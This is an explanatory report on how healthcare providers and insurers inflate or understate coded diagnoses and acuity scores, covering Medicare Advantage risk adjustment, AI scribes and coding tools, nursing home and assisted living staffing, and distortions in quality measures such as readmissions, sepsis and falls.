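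MedPAC's assumption of equal health is also open to challenge. If private plans attract people who are sicker than others of the same age and income, MedPAC will mistake real illness for heavy coding. A study supported by AHIP, from the data company Inovalon, did find that private plans attract costlier members. But it followed only 10,287 people who had joined at about 65 after three years of continuous insurance, and the USC Schaeffer Center argues that they are not typical of the 35.5 million members. (One of the two people who wrote that reply is a former vice chair of MedPAC.)

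Laboratory results provide a more direct test. According to MedPAC, a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues used laboratory data and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common among private plans' members than in traditional Medicare. Another research team found that diagnoses of obesity were 96% more common in the data insurers submit for payment than in traditional Medicare, and diagnoses of moderate kidney disease were 56% more common. The laboratory study did find more diabetes among private plans' members, so the two populations are not equally healthy in every respect. Still, most of the evidence supports MedPAC's view that differences in health can't explain the higher scores.

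### What payers have done about it

Since 2010, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has cut every private Medicare plan's risk scores by the same percentage to offset heavier coding, starting at 3.41% and reaching 5.9% in 2018. The cut saves money, but insurers differ widely in how heavily they code. In 2024, coding raised scores by less than the cut lowered them at about half of the organisations, with 16% of members, so these organisations lost money overall. Eight organisations had scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's and kept most of the gain.

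Heavy coding also helps an insurer compete. MedPAC imagines three insurers with identical members, each of whom costs $900 a month to care for. The first has a risk score of 0.97 and receives $15 a month per member to spend on extra benefits. The second records more diagnoses, which raises its score to 1.03, and it receives $52. The third has a score of 0.97 but the top quality rating, and it receives $49, slightly less than the insurer that coded more heavily.

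V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026, targets the diagnoses instead. It drops about 2,000 codes that seemed especially easy to inflate. It also gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, because private plans had recorded complications far more often than traditional Medicare. Insurers can no longer gain by recording complications, but they also get no extra money for patients who really have them. CMS accepts less precise payments in return for less distortion, as a payer does when it underuses a score.

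The early results are good. MedPAC calculates that in 2024 coding intensity would have been about 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. The reduction was largest, at 23 percentage points, for organisations that had been more than 25% above traditional Medicare, and almost zero for those that had been below it. The targeting was still imprecise. Two organisations that scored between 14.5 and 14.9% under the old model scored 11.8% and 0.5% under V28.

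Insurers may yet adapt. When CMS removed other diagnoses from the model between 2014 and 2016, coding intensity at first grew faster than before, and MedPAC's projection for 2026 does not explicitly account for a similar response. Lower payments can also lead to poorer benefits for members. KFF cites an analysis that found that, in the first two years of V28, insurers passed on 17 to 24% of the expected reduction in payments to members by cutting benefits or raising their costs, and absorbed the rest.

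From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, meaning those that an insurer doesn't connect to a particular visit. It expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. Earlier research estimated that these diagnoses contributed 1.8% to risk scores in 2021, so, as Fiedler (2026) of the Brookings Institution points out, CMS seems to assume that insurers will recover only a small part of the loss by other means. They may recover more, because they can try harder to link each diagnosis to a visit. In 2022, two-thirds of chart-review diagnoses were already linked. CMS also postponed a planned update of the risk model for 2027 to give insurers more time to adjust to V28, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments*.

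Of these measures, only audits check individual entries. CMS reviews whether medical records support the diagnoses for a sample of members. Its audits of 2007 data found overpayments well above 10% for most of the contracts it examined. But it recovered money only for the 7,437 people in the samples, a total of $13.7 million from 37 contracts. Such a small penalty, imposed years later, gives an insurer little financial reason to be careful.

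In 2023 CMS issued a rule that allowed it to apply the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, which would have greatly increased the penalties. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the rule because CMS had not followed the proper procedure for changing it. CMS has filed a notice of appeal. Meanwhile, it has announced that it will audit every eligible contract, and it selected 355 for its review of 2019 data.

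Even perfect audits would leave much of the $22 billion in place, because coding intensity includes accurate diagnoses that traditional Medicare would have missed, and these pass an audit. Audits would also reject some false diagnoses that add nothing to coding intensity because they are equally common in both programmes. MedPAC therefore recommends changing the formula to use two years of diagnoses, which would catch more of the chronic illness that traditional Medicare misses, and to exclude diagnoses found only in health risk assessments. CMS would then cut payments by enough to remove any remaining difference in coding.

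### AI tools that write the notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They save time, but a fuller note can also justify a higher billing code for the same visit. A December 2025 article, *Policy brief*, describes how the sales pitch for these tools has moved from relieving overworked doctors to raising revenue, and quotes one company as saying that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance".

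Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, studied 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared changes in billing among 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with changes among those who didn't. They measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare converts into doctors' fees. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year for each doctor at Medicare's 2025 rates. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the weekly increase came from extra work rather than higher codes.

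Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but this is weak evidence that the codes were accurate, since an insurer usually can't tell from a claim whether a visit was as complex as its code implies. The doctors also chose whether to use the tool, so those who adopted it may have differed from the rest. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate upcoding from accurate coding or extra services.

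Other estimates are larger but harder to interpret. One health system gained $1,004 a month per clinician, about four times the San Francisco figure, according to an October 2026 report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute covered in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026). Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI enabled scribing* found a shift towards higher-paying visit codes at six health systems that had announced they were using scribes. The data run from 2018 to 2024, and the rules for coding office visits changed nationwide in 2021, which could have raised codes without any AI. Trilliant's chief research officer acknowledged that the increase might reflect better documentation in an interview for Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*

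Hospitals also use AI to search records for billable conditions. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, estimates that AI-assisted hospital coding cost its members $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, 2026). About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved hospital stays into higher-paying groups (*Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, from the news site Bot Mutiny, 2026). Software can derive some of these diagnoses, such as anaemia after bowel surgery, from a single laboratory value. The association found no matching change in treatment.

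The American Hospital Association calls such accusations unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker and more complex patients. Companies that make the tools blame the billing system, LaPointe reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026). Each side has money at stake, and the insurers are inconsistent. The Blue Cross association helped fund a report disputing MedPAC's estimate of favourable selection in Medicare Advantage, where higher risk scores bring insurers more money.

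Scribes probably raise billing somewhat, but no study yet shows how much of the increase is unjustified. Their use of audio recordings could make this easier to find out. If health systems kept a random sample of the recordings, independent reviewers could check whether each note and code matched what happened during the visit. Reviewers would still have to judge whether a doctor asked about an additional symptom to help the patient or to raise the bill.

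## Acuity scores that set both income and staffing

A hospital can collect more for an extra diagnosis without hiring anyone. A nursing home that records a resident as needing more help may also collect more, but the same record can raise the number of staff the government expects it to have. The cost of those staff could discourage the home from overstating residents' needs, depending on how that cost compares with the extra income and whether anyone checks that the staff are there.

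### The Minimum Data Set

In American nursing homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients, the home's own staff fill in a federal form, the Minimum Data Set (MDS), for every resident on arrival and at regular intervals afterwards. They record the resident's diagnoses, treatments, mood and memory, and how much help she needs to eat, use the toilet or get from bed to a chair. The home uses the answers to plan her care and also sends them to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS).

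Medicare pays nursing homes by the day for short stays, usually after a patient has been in hospital. In October 2019, CMS replaced its payment formula with the Patient-Driven Payment Model, which adds together separate amounts for nursing, three kinds of therapy, and drugs and supplies, plus a flat amount for overheads. Most of these amounts depend on the MDS. For nursing, CMS multiplies a base rate by a weight called the nursing case-mix index, which is higher for residents who need more care. Many states also use the MDS to set what Medicaid pays for long-term nursing home residents.

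CMS also gives each home a public star rating for staffing. According to a 2023 CMS memo, the agency takes staff hours from payroll records and adjusts them for residents' needs as recorded in the MDS. Until 2024 the adjustment relied on the classification that CMS had stopped using for payment in 2019. It now uses the payment model's nursing case-mix index, according to the trade publication McKnight's, so the same index affects both a home's income and its expected staffing.

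Suppose a home supplies 3.6 hours of nursing per resident per day. If its recorded case mix is average, CMS rates it on 3.6 hours. If its recorded case mix is 20% above average, CMS expects 20% more staff and rates the home on only 3.0 hours. A home that overstates its residents' needs will therefore earn more but appear less well staffed.

### When extra care costs less than it brings in

In an invented example, recording a resident one level higher brings a home $30 a day and obliges it to give her 20 more minutes of care, which cost $14. A home that overstates her needs gains $16 a day if it provides the extra care and $30 if it doesn't. The duty to provide care therefore roughly halves the reward for exaggerating, but only in homes that obey it.

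Better enforcement would solve only part of the problem. If inspectors caught one case of missing care in ten, a fine of $140 a day would make skipping the care cost $14 on average, the same as providing it. A slightly larger fine would make providing the care less expensive than skipping it, but the home would still gain $16 by overstating the resident's needs. That gain would disappear only if the payment fell to $14 or the required care rose to about 43 minutes, which would cost $30 at the same wage. Either change would make the extra payment equal to the extra cost, as when p equals c in the earlier model.

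The federal staffing rating is weaker than the duty in this example because it doesn't require a home to supply a set number of minutes. A home can accept a lower rating and keep the whole $30. It loses money only if families or hospitals then send fewer patients.

### Therapy up to the threshold

Before October 2019, Medicare's daily rate depended heavily on how much therapy a patient received in a week, so homes generally had to provide the therapy to be paid for it. The highest therapy group required 720 minutes a week. Between 2000 and 2017, the share of days in the "ultra-high" groups rose from 8% to 62%, according to MedPAC's *Payment issues in post-acute care* (2019). Patients' characteristics changed far less. CMS also found that the minutes in each group clustered just above the minimum. If patients' needs had determined the amount of therapy, the minutes should have been spread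 across the range.

Homes adjusted the type of therapy just as quickly. When a therapist treated two patients at once on different activities, every minute used to count in full for both. In fiscal year 2011 CMS began to divide those minutes between the patients, and such sessions fell from a quarter of all therapy to 0.8%. Group sessions, whose minutes CMS did not yet divide, rose from less than 1% to 7.4%. A year later CMS divided group minutes too, and group sessions fell to 0.1%.

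These homes presumably delivered most of this therapy, so they resemble the home in the example that supplies the extra minutes. But the payment rules influenced how much therapy patients got and whether they got it individually.

The new model pays for therapy according to the patient's recorded condition, whether or not she receives any. CMS later reported that therapy fell by about 30% soon after the change. Homes also recorded more swallowing disorders and depression, which could now raise the payment for many more patients. The pandemic didn't cause the initial drop, which came months before it. The drop doesn't prove that patients went without therapy they needed, since the old rules had encouraged homes to give too much. Some of the newly recorded conditions may also have been real, since homes previously had little reason to look for them. CMS decided it was paying more than it had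 intended and cut its rates by 4.6% over two years.

### Two records of the same patient

Payment also depends on function, which is how much a patient can do without help. Under the old rules, Medicare paid 20% more for an ultra-high therapy patient with a function score of 6 than for one with a score of 5. Staff could raise a patient's score from 5 to 6 by recording that she needed "limited assistance" instead of "supervision" in a single activity.

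Nursing homes don't seem to have exaggerated patients' disabilities much to earn more. MedPAC found that, among patients who received the same amount of therapy, the share of days assigned to each level of function changed little between 2012 and 2017. A 2014 study by Bowblis and Brunt, which MedPAC cites, found strong signs that homes had inflated therapy but none that they had exaggerated disabilities. Bowblis and Brunt suggested that therapy was easier to inflate because there were no clinical guidelines on how much a patient should have. The staffing rating may also have discouraged exaggeration, but these results can't separate its effect from that of having an easier way to earn more.

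The evidence against rehabilitation hospitals, which assess patients with a different form, is stronger. A lower motor score on this form means greater disability. In 2013, stroke patients without paralysis in the most profitable of these hospitals averaged 29.0, while paralysed stroke patients in the least profitable averaged 29.2. Yet the most profitable hospitals generally admitted patients who had been less seriously ill during their earlier hospital stay. Some people in the industry blamed differences in staff training, while others thought hospitals were responding to the payment rules.

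MedPAC also compared two records of the same patient. By 2017 nursing homes were answering two sets of questions about function, one for payment and a newer one for measuring quality. MedPAC took almost 1.9 million admission assessments and used each set of questions to sort the patients into five levels of function. The two sets gave the same level in only 47% of assessments. The quality questions made the patient look one level more able than the payment questions did in 26% of assessments, and one level less able in 18%.

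The payment questions asked about the patient's worst performance over several days, while the quality questions asked about her usual performance, so an honest assessor would often record more ability on the quality questions. The 26% of cases that fit this pattern are therefore not necessarily exaggeration for money. The 18% in which patients looked less able on the quality questions are harder to explain, because nobody's usual performance is worse than her worst. Some of these contradictions may come from MedPAC's method of converting two different scales into the same five levels, but they still suggest that much of the disagreement in nursing homes was error. In rehabilitation hospitals the differences were more one-sided. Patients looked one level more able on the quality questions in 39% of assessments, and one level less able in no more than 8%.

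Patients who moved from a rehabilitation hospital to a nursing home provide another comparison, because both places assessed them within three days. On the payment questions, the nursing home recorded a lower level of function than the hospital for 58% of patients and a higher level for 10%. On the quality questions, it recorded a lower level for 44% and a higher level for 10%. The gap may be smaller on the quality questions because the financial incentive was weaker, but those were also the only questions that both places worded identically.

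Quality measures also create an incentive, because a provider looks better if its patients arrive weak and leave strong. So the hospital may have overstated patients' abilities at discharge, or the nursing home may have understated them on arrival. MedPAC concluded that Medicare should be cautious about basing any payment on function. MedPAC (2020) noted the following year that the new payment models still base payment partly on function.

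### Assisted living: bills and rosters

Assisted living homes look after people who need daily help but usually less medical care than nursing home residents. No federal law sets staffing levels for these homes. Many companies assess each resident and charge more for those who need more help. In a series of lawsuits, residents have alleged that companies used the assessments to set bills but based staffing on labour budgets.

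Brookdale Senior Living, the largest operator in the United States, uses a system called Service Alignment. The Washington Post's *Assisted living managers say an algorithm prevented hiring enough staff* (2024) traces it to executives who used stopwatches to time care workers making beds and changing residents. Staff assess which tasks each resident needs help with. The software gives each task a standard number of minutes, adds them up for the whole home, and calculates how many workers each shift requires.

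The assessment also affects what residents pay. At one home, Brookdale charged people with special cognitive or psychological needs an extra $468 to $703 a month, and the software allotted them an average of about 14 more minutes of care a day. That is roughly $66 to $99 per allotted hour. The fee has to cover overheads as well as wages, so what is left after wages isn't all profit.

Brookdale both assesses the residents and sets the standard times, so even accurate assessments could lead to understaffing if the times were too short. Several former managers told the newspaper that the times were too short. At a home near Fort Worth, for example, residents often couldn't undress, shower and dress again in the 20 minutes allowed. When a resident regularly needed longer, staff were supposed to report it so that a manager could reassess her, which might raise her fee. Patricia McNeal, who managed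 a home in Jacksonville, said that Brookdale sent people to reassess her residents several times but never gave her more staff hours.

An internal email made public in court records told regional managers that no home would get more than two additional full-time employees when it moved to the system, whatever the software recommended. The woman who wrote it told the newspaper that she wanted to help managers evaluate the new recommendations and adjust them to residents' needs. Former employees also said that managers who repeatedly exceeded the recommended staffing could lose part of their bonus. Brookdale called that claim inaccurate.

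Brookdale told McKnight's Senior Living that Service Alignment does not limit staffing or determine the cost of care, and that local managers are free to adjust staffing. It made some exceptions, including at a Chicago home where small lifts slowed trips to dinner. Brookdale sent someone to time the trips and then restored the previous staffing level.

### What the courts decided

Residents sued Brookdale in California in 2017. Their experts compared the time that residents' assessed services would take with the hours that staff worked at six homes, and one expert calculated an average daily shortfall of 41.5%. Brookdale objected that care workers can combine tasks and help several residents at once. In *Eidler et al v. Brookdale Senior Living, Inc. et al* (Gilliam, 2023), the federal judge accepted the experts' evidence for deciding whether residents could sue as a group. But the judge refused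 to certify a class over staffing because the experts' results differed widely between homes, local directors had some discretion over staffing, and residents had bought different services at different prices. The judge did not decide whether the homes had too few staff.

Other courts have been more willing to hear such cases as class actions. Hanson Bridgett's *Class Action Staffing Claims Against Senior Living Communities* (2023) reports that in August 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a class action against another operator, Sunrise Senior Living. The Sunrise residents had made much the same argument, that the company misled them about whether it had enough staff to provide the promised care. In Tennessee, a judge had already allowed residents' breach of contract claims against Brookdale to proceed, according to Mealey's (2020). An expert for those residents examined seven North Carolina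 homes and found that each fell below the state's minimum staffing on at least 10% of shifts. Brookdale's expert replied that this analysis left out cooks and other employees who sometimes helped with care.

The California case ended in October 2025 with a settlement mainly about access for disabled people. Brookdale agreed to renovate three homes and to let residents stay in their wheelchairs on its buses. It also agreed to use clearer language about staffing with residents at two homes and to send the residents' lawyers staffing information about those homes for two years, according to RBGG, one of the law firms. The terms RBGG describes don't include hiring more staff.

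A shareholder's lawsuit over Service Alignment also ended in 2025. Brookdale denied the claims but agreed to change its corporate governance and pay $1.9 million in legal costs (Bonvissuto, 2025, *Brookdale to implement reforms, pay $1.9 million in attorney's fees*). The court documents did not specify the governance changes.

Two earlier settlements involved larger sums. Aegis Living agreed in 2021 to pay $16.25 million to settle two class actions in which residents alleged that it based staffing on predetermined budgets instead of their needs. Emeritus, which merged with Brookdale in 2014, settled for $13.5 million in 2016 after residents alleged that it had misled them about using a computerised assessment to determine staffing. A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so neither settlement proves the allegations.

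McKnight's Senior Living reported in 2024 that Chancellor Senior Management, which runs four assisted living homes, faced a lawsuit alleging that it calculated how many hours of care each resident needed and used the result for billing but not for staffing. If that is true, the company had no need to exaggerate anyone's condition, because it could charge for accurately assessed needs without providing the staff to meet them.

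### Nurses who score their own workload

On many hospital wards, nurses score how much care each patient needs, and managers use the total to decide how many nurses the ward should have. Nobody on the ward earns more from a high score, but it may bring another nurse to share the work. The managers who pay for that nurse have an interest in lower scores.

Some managers worry about "acuity creep", in which scores rise over time although patients' needs don't. Much of the evidence for it is managers' own experience. Patients on the wards may really be sicker, because hospitals now send many others home sooner than they used to. A nurse from another ward could check for creep by scoring a sample of the same patients without knowing their first scores.

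Managers can also make the problem worse by cutting every ward's score by a tenth when they suspect that scores are inflated. A ward that has scored its patients honestly will then lose staff. This gives its nurses a reason to score higher next month, which will seem to confirm the managers' suspicion.

### Which checks work

Payroll records are a useful check on acuity scores because they come from a different source. A nursing home can describe its residents as sicker without hiring anyone, but its acuity-adjusted staffing will then fall. It would also have to falsify its payroll records to hide the drop.

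The way CMS calculates the rating weakens this check. McLaughlin and Harrington (2025) note that CMS sets expected staffing relative to national averages and ranks homes against one another. If every home overstated its residents' needs by 10%, the average would also rise by 10%, and no home's rating would change. CMS says that when it changed the adjustment in July 2024, it also moved the thresholds to keep the overall distribution of points the same. The rating therefore discourages a home from exaggerating more than its competitors, but it can't stop them all from exaggerating together. A fixed number of minutes for each level of need, like the Australian targets, would avoid this problem.

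Checks on the assessments have been weak. In 2019, MedPAC reported that providers vouched for the accuracy of their own assessments and that Medicare didn't audit them against medical records or have an independent assessor examine the same patient.

Many assisted living residents pay their own bills, so they have a reason to question an inflated assessment, and they or their families can judge how much help they need. But they can't easily tell whether the home has enough staff for all its residents. Lawsuits can reveal staffing records, but the California case took eight years. Brookdale says local managers' freedom to set staffing protects residents, but that freedom also made it harder for residents to sue as a group.

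Staffing costs are most likely to restrain exaggeration when a higher score creates a fixed duty to provide care, the care costs about as much as the extra payment, and someone checks the hours against payroll. The company being paid should not decide how many minutes each need is worth. Even then, a home with spare staff could gain by overstating needs. The staffing duty also does not keep the rest of the form accurate. For example, homes have a reason to leave out falls, which count against their quality ratings.

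## What inflated records do to quality ratings and research

Officials who rate hospitals and researchers who track diseases often work from records that providers wrote partly to get paid. Providers have a reason to record more illness when it raises their payment, and less harm when reporting it would lower their rating. Both practices can make care look better than it is.

### How extra diagnoses improve a death rate

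A hospital with sicker patients will have more deaths, so a fair rating has to allow for how sick they were. The usual method is risk adjustment, in which a formula gives each patient a probability of dying based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. The sum of these probabilities is the hospital's expected number of deaths. Raters divide the actual deaths by the expected deaths.

Suppose 10 patients die at a hospital and the formula gives 10 expected deaths, for a ratio of 1.0. The next year the hospital treats identical patients the same way and 10 die again, but its coders list more of each patient's conditions. Expected deaths rise to 12.5 and the ratio falls to 0.8, so the hospital now seems to have a fifth fewer deaths than it should.

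Inflated coding can also hurt hospitals that don't change how they code. Suppose a second hospital has the same patients and the same 10 deaths, but still codes as it did before. Together the two hospitals have 20 deaths and 22.5 expected deaths. If the raters scale the formula down so that the totals match, the first hospital's ratio becomes 0.9 and the second's becomes 1.125. The second hospital looks worse than average only because its coders list fewer conditions.

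The added diagnoses may all be correct. If the first hospital used to leave out real illnesses, its new ratio may even be more accurate than its old one. But anyone who compares the two years will still see an improvement that didn't happen.

### The dispute over hospital readmissions

In March 2010 Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts Medicare payments to hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days of discharge. The penalties began in October 2012 and at first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. Risk-adjusted readmission rates fell, mostly between the law's passage and the first penalties, and many people credited the program.

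In 2018, Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues questioned the reported reduction in hospital readmissions after studying 6.3 million admissions between 2008 and 2014. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at 3,259 hospitals that faced penalties and by 20% at 1,115 that didn't. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, they attributed 63% of the reported reduction to the way hospitals coded diagnoses. They couldn't tell how much of the extra coding was gaming and how much reflected sicker patients. One of them, Andrew Ryan, added that hospitals might have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme rather than too many after it.

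A year later, Ody, Msall and colleagues offered a more mundane explanation in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*. Until 2011, the electronic claim form had room for nine or ten diagnoses, and the new version had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of hospital stays listed nine or ten diagnoses. By January 2011, 70% listed eleven or more. Hospitals already had payment reasons to list secondary diagnoses, and many seem to have run out of space on the old form.

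Ody and colleagues then recalculated each patient's risk using only the first nine codes on every claim. This made almost no difference to the adjusted readmission rate until December 2010, but after that the two versions diverged. With all the codes, the rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than its earlier trend. With nine codes, it fell 0.54 points a year faster, which is 48% less.

Their explanation also makes gaming a less likely reason for the gap Ibrahim's team found between the two groups of hospitals. Patients at the penalised hospitals had more diagnoses to begin with, so the old limit had hidden more of those diagnoses. Gaming would also have been difficult because the programme calculates risk largely from claims in the year before the admission, so a hospital would have had to code a patient's earlier care more heavily.

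About 1.35 percentage points of extra decline remained over thirty months, from a starting readmission rate of roughly 20.5%. But readmissions fell by about the same proportion for conditions without penalties and at exempt hospitals. Ody and colleagues concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions across the whole system, by about half as much as earlier researchers had estimated.

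MedPAC still considers the programme a success. Its best evidence is the raw readmission rate, which recorded severity can't affect. The rate for all conditions together fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016. (MedPAC had first reported 15.0%, because it missed readmissions after the end of the fiscal year.) MedPAC also argues that patients really were getting sicker, so the raw rate understates the improvement. It cites figures that don't depend on how many diagnoses a coder lists. Between 2010 and 2017, pneumonia admissions per person fell by 21.9%, probably because doctors treated more of the milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home without nursing help fell from 49.1% to 45.1%, while more went to hospices and nursing homes.

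Researchers at Harvard Medical School suggest that the fall in hospital admissions may have caused the fall in readmissions (Medical Xpress, *Study offers alternative explanation for much-heralded decline in hospital readmission rates*, 2019). A readmission is also an admission, so anything that keeps people out of hospital in general tends to reduce both. Raw readmission rates also leave out returning patients whom a hospital treats in the emergency department or keeps "under observation".

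The raw figures are good evidence that readmissions fell, though by less than the adjusted rates suggested. They are much weaker evidence that the penalties caused the decline, because MedPAC's argument doesn't explain why readmissions fell by similar proportions where there were no penalties.

### Sepsis in billing codes and in clinical records

Changes in coding can also distort death rates that are not adjusted for severity. In late 2016, new instructions required American hospitals to list chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as the main diagnosis for patients who had both a COPD flare-up and a chest infection, even when pneumonia was the chief reason for the stay. The next year, death rates rose for both diseases, yet the rate for the two groups combined fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.9%. MedPAC suggests that the reclassified patients were less likely to die than other pneumonia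 patients but more likely to die than other COPD patients, so moving them raised both death rates.

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a larger case of the same problem. Studies of billing data had found a dramatic rise in severe sepsis and a fall in the share of patients who died of it, but the codes for severe sepsis and septic shock dated only from 2002. *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that doctors and coders were recording sepsis more diligently, partly because they had become more aware of it and payers rewarded diagnoses of more severe illness.

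Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) counted sepsis cases in two ways at 409 hospitals to find out whether the disease itself had become more common (*Incidence and trends of sepsis in US hospitals*). One count used billing codes. The other used clinical records to find patients with both failing organs and signs of a suspected infection. Those signs included blood cultures and antibiotics, as MDedge explains.

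| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Share of patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Share who died or went to a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |

Over five years, the coded rate would grow by 63% and the clinical rate by 3%. The clinical increase was too small to distinguish from no change, although the data were consistent with growth of up to 3.5% a year. Most of the apparent rise in these years therefore came from changes in coding.

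The change in coding probably also explains much of the apparent fall in deaths. Suppose coders label 100 patients as having sepsis and 30 of them die. If they later add 60 milder cases, of whom 6 die, the death rate drops from 30% to 22.5% even though treatment has not improved. Even the clinical records may slightly overstate hospitals' improvement. Deaths in hospital fell, but the combined figure for deaths and hospice discharges did not change significantly, which suggests that some patients were dying elsewhere.

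Coders could have added sepsis cases for years without inventing any, just by recording more of the ones they had been missing. When reviewers checked a sample of medical records, the billing codes had identified only 32% of true cases, compared with 70% for the clinical criteria. About three-quarters of the patients with a sepsis code had the condition.

Codes can also drift the other way. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, the clinical rate rose by 2.8% a year between 2009 and 2018, while the rate based on explicit sepsis codes fell by 4.0% a year. A researcher who corrected the coded figures on the assumption that codes always exaggerate would have made them less accurate.

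### Infections recorded as present on admission

The pressure described so far is to record more, but hospitals are under pressure to record fewer of the infections that patients catch there. Since October 2008 Medicare has refused to pay the extra cost of treating certain preventable infections unless the hospital marks them as "present on admission", which usually means that staff found them within 48 hours. The mark also affects the infection rates that Medicare publishes and, since October 2014, a separate financial penalty. A hospital can therefore protect its income and reputation by marking an infection as present on admission.

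*Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs*, by Bastani, Goh and Bayati, tests for upcoding by comparing states. Eight states had strict rules on reporting medical harm before 2008, requiring at least two of three details: a number that identified the patient's records, a detailed description of the event, and its cause. These details make a false report easier to catch. The study covers bloodstream and urinary tract infections that patients can get from tubes inserted during treatment, using a 5% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 2009 and 2010.

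After adjustment for patients' health and background, hospitals in the strict states marked about 1.2 fewer infections per 1,000 stays as present on admission and reported about 0.5 more as acquired in hospital. Sicker patients in the other states can't easily explain both differences, because they would tend to have more infections of both kinds. Care in the other states was worse on most published measures, so better care is unlikely to explain why they reported fewer hospital-acquired infections.

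Bastani and colleagues estimate that in the less strict states at least 10,800 of 58,500 infections a year, or 18.5%, were wrongly marked as present on admission. They put the cost to Medicare at about $200 million. That figure is very uncertain because bloodstream infections account for most of it, and their cost could be anywhere from $2 million to $989 million.

The 18.5% figure depends on hospitals in strict states being at least as good as others at recording infections that patients really did bring in. Those hospitals might instead label doubtful cases as their own fault to avoid trouble with an auditor. Some of the gap would then come from strict-state hospitals recording too few infections as brought in by patients. Chart reviews haven't settled the matter. A review of 80 records at the University of Michigan found frequent errors in the hospital's favour, while the federal health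 department's inspector general reviewed a few hundred records nationwide and found very few.

If the estimate is roughly right, larger penalties could backfire, because they would give hospitals more reason to relabel infections as well as to prevent them. Hospitals that report honestly would pay the most in penalties.

### Falls missing from nursing home assessments

Researchers can check nursing homes' reports of falls more directly, because a resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital sends Medicare a bill. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, matched hospital bills with the Minimum Data Set, the assessment form that homes fill in themselves. They counted a fall only if the resident went to hospital from the home and came straight back to it, so staff should have known about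 the fall.

Hospital bills from 2011 to 2015 showed 150,828 falls with major injuries among nursing home residents. Homes had reported 57.5% of these falls in the answer used for the public ratings. They reported 46.4% of falls among residents who weren't white, compared with 59.0% among white residents. Across homes, the correlation between the published fall rate and the rate based on hospital bills was only 0.22, so families could learn very little from the published rate about which homes had more falls.

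The same form also covers falls in the month before a new resident arrived. Homes reported 94.3% of those falls, for which they couldn't be blamed, although they had to learn about them from relatives or old records. Sanghavi and colleagues point out that differences in paperwork between admission and discharge could also explain the gap. Some homes reported the fall but not the serious injury, perhaps because staff filled in the form before they knew the hospital's diagnosis.

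*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) compares nursing homes that reported few of their serious falls with homes that reported nearly all of them. The two groups had similar rates of hospital stays for falls, at 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents, but their published fall rates averaged 2.6% and 3.7%. The homes that underreported also had more stars for quality, which depends largely on what homes report, and fewer stars for staffing and inspections, which come from payroll data and state inspectors.

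These homes may not have been careless or dishonest about everything. In states where homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their pressure ulcers, so checking one answer is a poor way to judge the accuracy of the others.

A later study by the HHS inspector general, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), found almost the same rate of missing falls as the first study, a decade after that study's data ended. It also found that homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls in the hospital data. A family that chose a home for its low fall rate would therefore often have chosen one that underreported falls.

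### Choosing a record to compare with

The sepsis and falls studies both check a score against a second record that nobody has a financial reason to change on the point being checked, even if they have reason to change other parts of it. A hospital gains nothing by hiding a nursing home resident's fall, so its bill is a fair check on whether the fall happened. The same bill would be a poor check on how many other illnesses the resident had, because hospitals are paid from these bills and have good reason to add diagnoses to them.

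Without such a record, researchers need another comparison. Comparing states, as Bastani and colleagues did, requires more assumptions than comparing two records of the same patient.

Even a good second record covers only part of what happened. The falls studies miss residents who never went to hospital, and because they start from hospital bills, they can't detect falls that homes reported by mistake. The second record can also change over time. If doctors began to order more blood cultures and prescribe antibiotics sooner, more of the same patients would meet Rhee's clinical criteria for sepsis.

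Two records that share a source, such as a bill and the chart it was based on, can agree and both be wrong. When two records disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the cause was fraud or a mistake, such as a busy nurse ticking the wrong box.

CMS has started to build the comparison into its own measure of falls by adding hospital bills, including those for emergency visits and observation stays, to what homes report. It consulted an expert panel in May 2025, according to its *NHQI Spotlights and Announcements* (2025). The new version applies to one reporting programme for short Medicare stays, according to *CMS Releases Technical Specification for Updated SNF QRP Falls with Major Injury*, a notice from the industry association AHCA/NCAL. In March 2026 it was not yet part of the five-star ratings, according to LeadingAge Minnesota's *The Future of the Falls with Major Injury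 Quality Measure* (2026).

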